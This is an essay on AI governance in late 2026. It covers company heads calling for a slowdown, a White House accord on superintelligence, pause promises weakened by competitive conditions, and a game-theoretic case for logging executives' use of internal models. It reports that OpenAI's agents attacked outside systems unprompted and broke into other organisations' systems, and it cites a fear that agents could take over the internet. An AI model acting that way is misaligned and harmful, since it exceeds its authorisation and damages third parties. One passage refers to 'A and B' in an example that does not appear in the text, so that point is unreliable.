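On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that development was moving too fast. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

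Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the leaders think AI is improving too quickly but no company can slow down by itself. The second claim fits Amodei's essay best, while Musk's three-word statement committed him to much less. Amodei proposes three steps, and the first, admitting outside evaluators, is the only one Anthropic would take regardless of what others did. The second, limiting the rate of progress, would require companies in democracies to coordinate, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third would also require authoritarian governments to take part.

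David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls would look like a bid to capture regulation. The dare has some merit, since a company that truly believed its warnings could do more alone than these companies had offered. OpenAI said that autumn that it had paused training of its most capable models, so a company evidently can slow down alone for a while. But pausing is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, and it would still have to pay those bills during a pause.

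Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

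The controls in the accord concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. Mascellino's account mentions no limits on what a chief executive may do with a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If executives can dismiss an internal team's warnings, that team is only advisory, however many layers surround it.

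### Promises that depend on competitors

The Future of Life Institute found weakened promises to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and must announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

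This reasoning is defensible for safeguards on a public model. If one company already sells a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second company protects fewer people by holding back a similar one. The same policies also let companies weaken their safeguards in response to one another, as A and B did in the example.

That reasoning does not apply to controls on leaders. Even if Meta lets Mark Zuckerberg use internal models without logs, an Anthropic rule requiring logs of Dario Amodei's sessions still protects anyone Amodei might harm. A company that adopted such a rule only if its competitors did would need some other justification for that condition.

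### Would an agreement between companies help?

The main obstacle to slowing research is that a company that slows alone falls behind, and coordination between companies addresses this. A company can constrain its leader without falling behind, even if its rivals don't do the same, so an agreement would only remove an excuse for not doing it.

An agreement between rivals could still give leaders a motive to accept supervision, which they now lack. Suppose two chief executives each value their own unsupervised access at 8 and the other's supervision at 20. Each would gain 12 from an agreement that put both under supervision.

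| | The other is supervised | The other is unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts supervision** | 0 | −20 |
| **Refuses supervision** | 8 | −12 |

Each leader does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If both refuse, both end up at −12, so they would gain from a deal in which both accept. If both rated their fear of the other at only 5, they would each be at 3 without a deal and would have no reason to make one. So a deal is most likely between leaders who deeply distrust each other, as Musk once distrusted Hassabis. Someone would need to check that both sets of logs were running, which outside evaluators with access to both companies could do. Competition law should be less of an obstacle than it is for a joint slowdown, because logging two people's sessions doesn't restrict what either company sells.

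People outside these companies can ask for the control before any such pact exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They ask AI companies to start by publishing who holds each power to decide or to stop, which a company could do within a week without disclosing or slowing its research. The first company to do so would face some administrative expense and embarrassment.

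Other companies might then copy it. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice just to fit in. He objects that Anthropic also speeds up the wider race by staying in front. That objection applies less here, because a company can log its chief executive's sessions without being in front.

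The September accord is an easy place to begin. Its six signatories have already agreed that an independent board committee should receive reports from auditors. Any one of them could add its executives' use of internal models to those reports without asking the other five.
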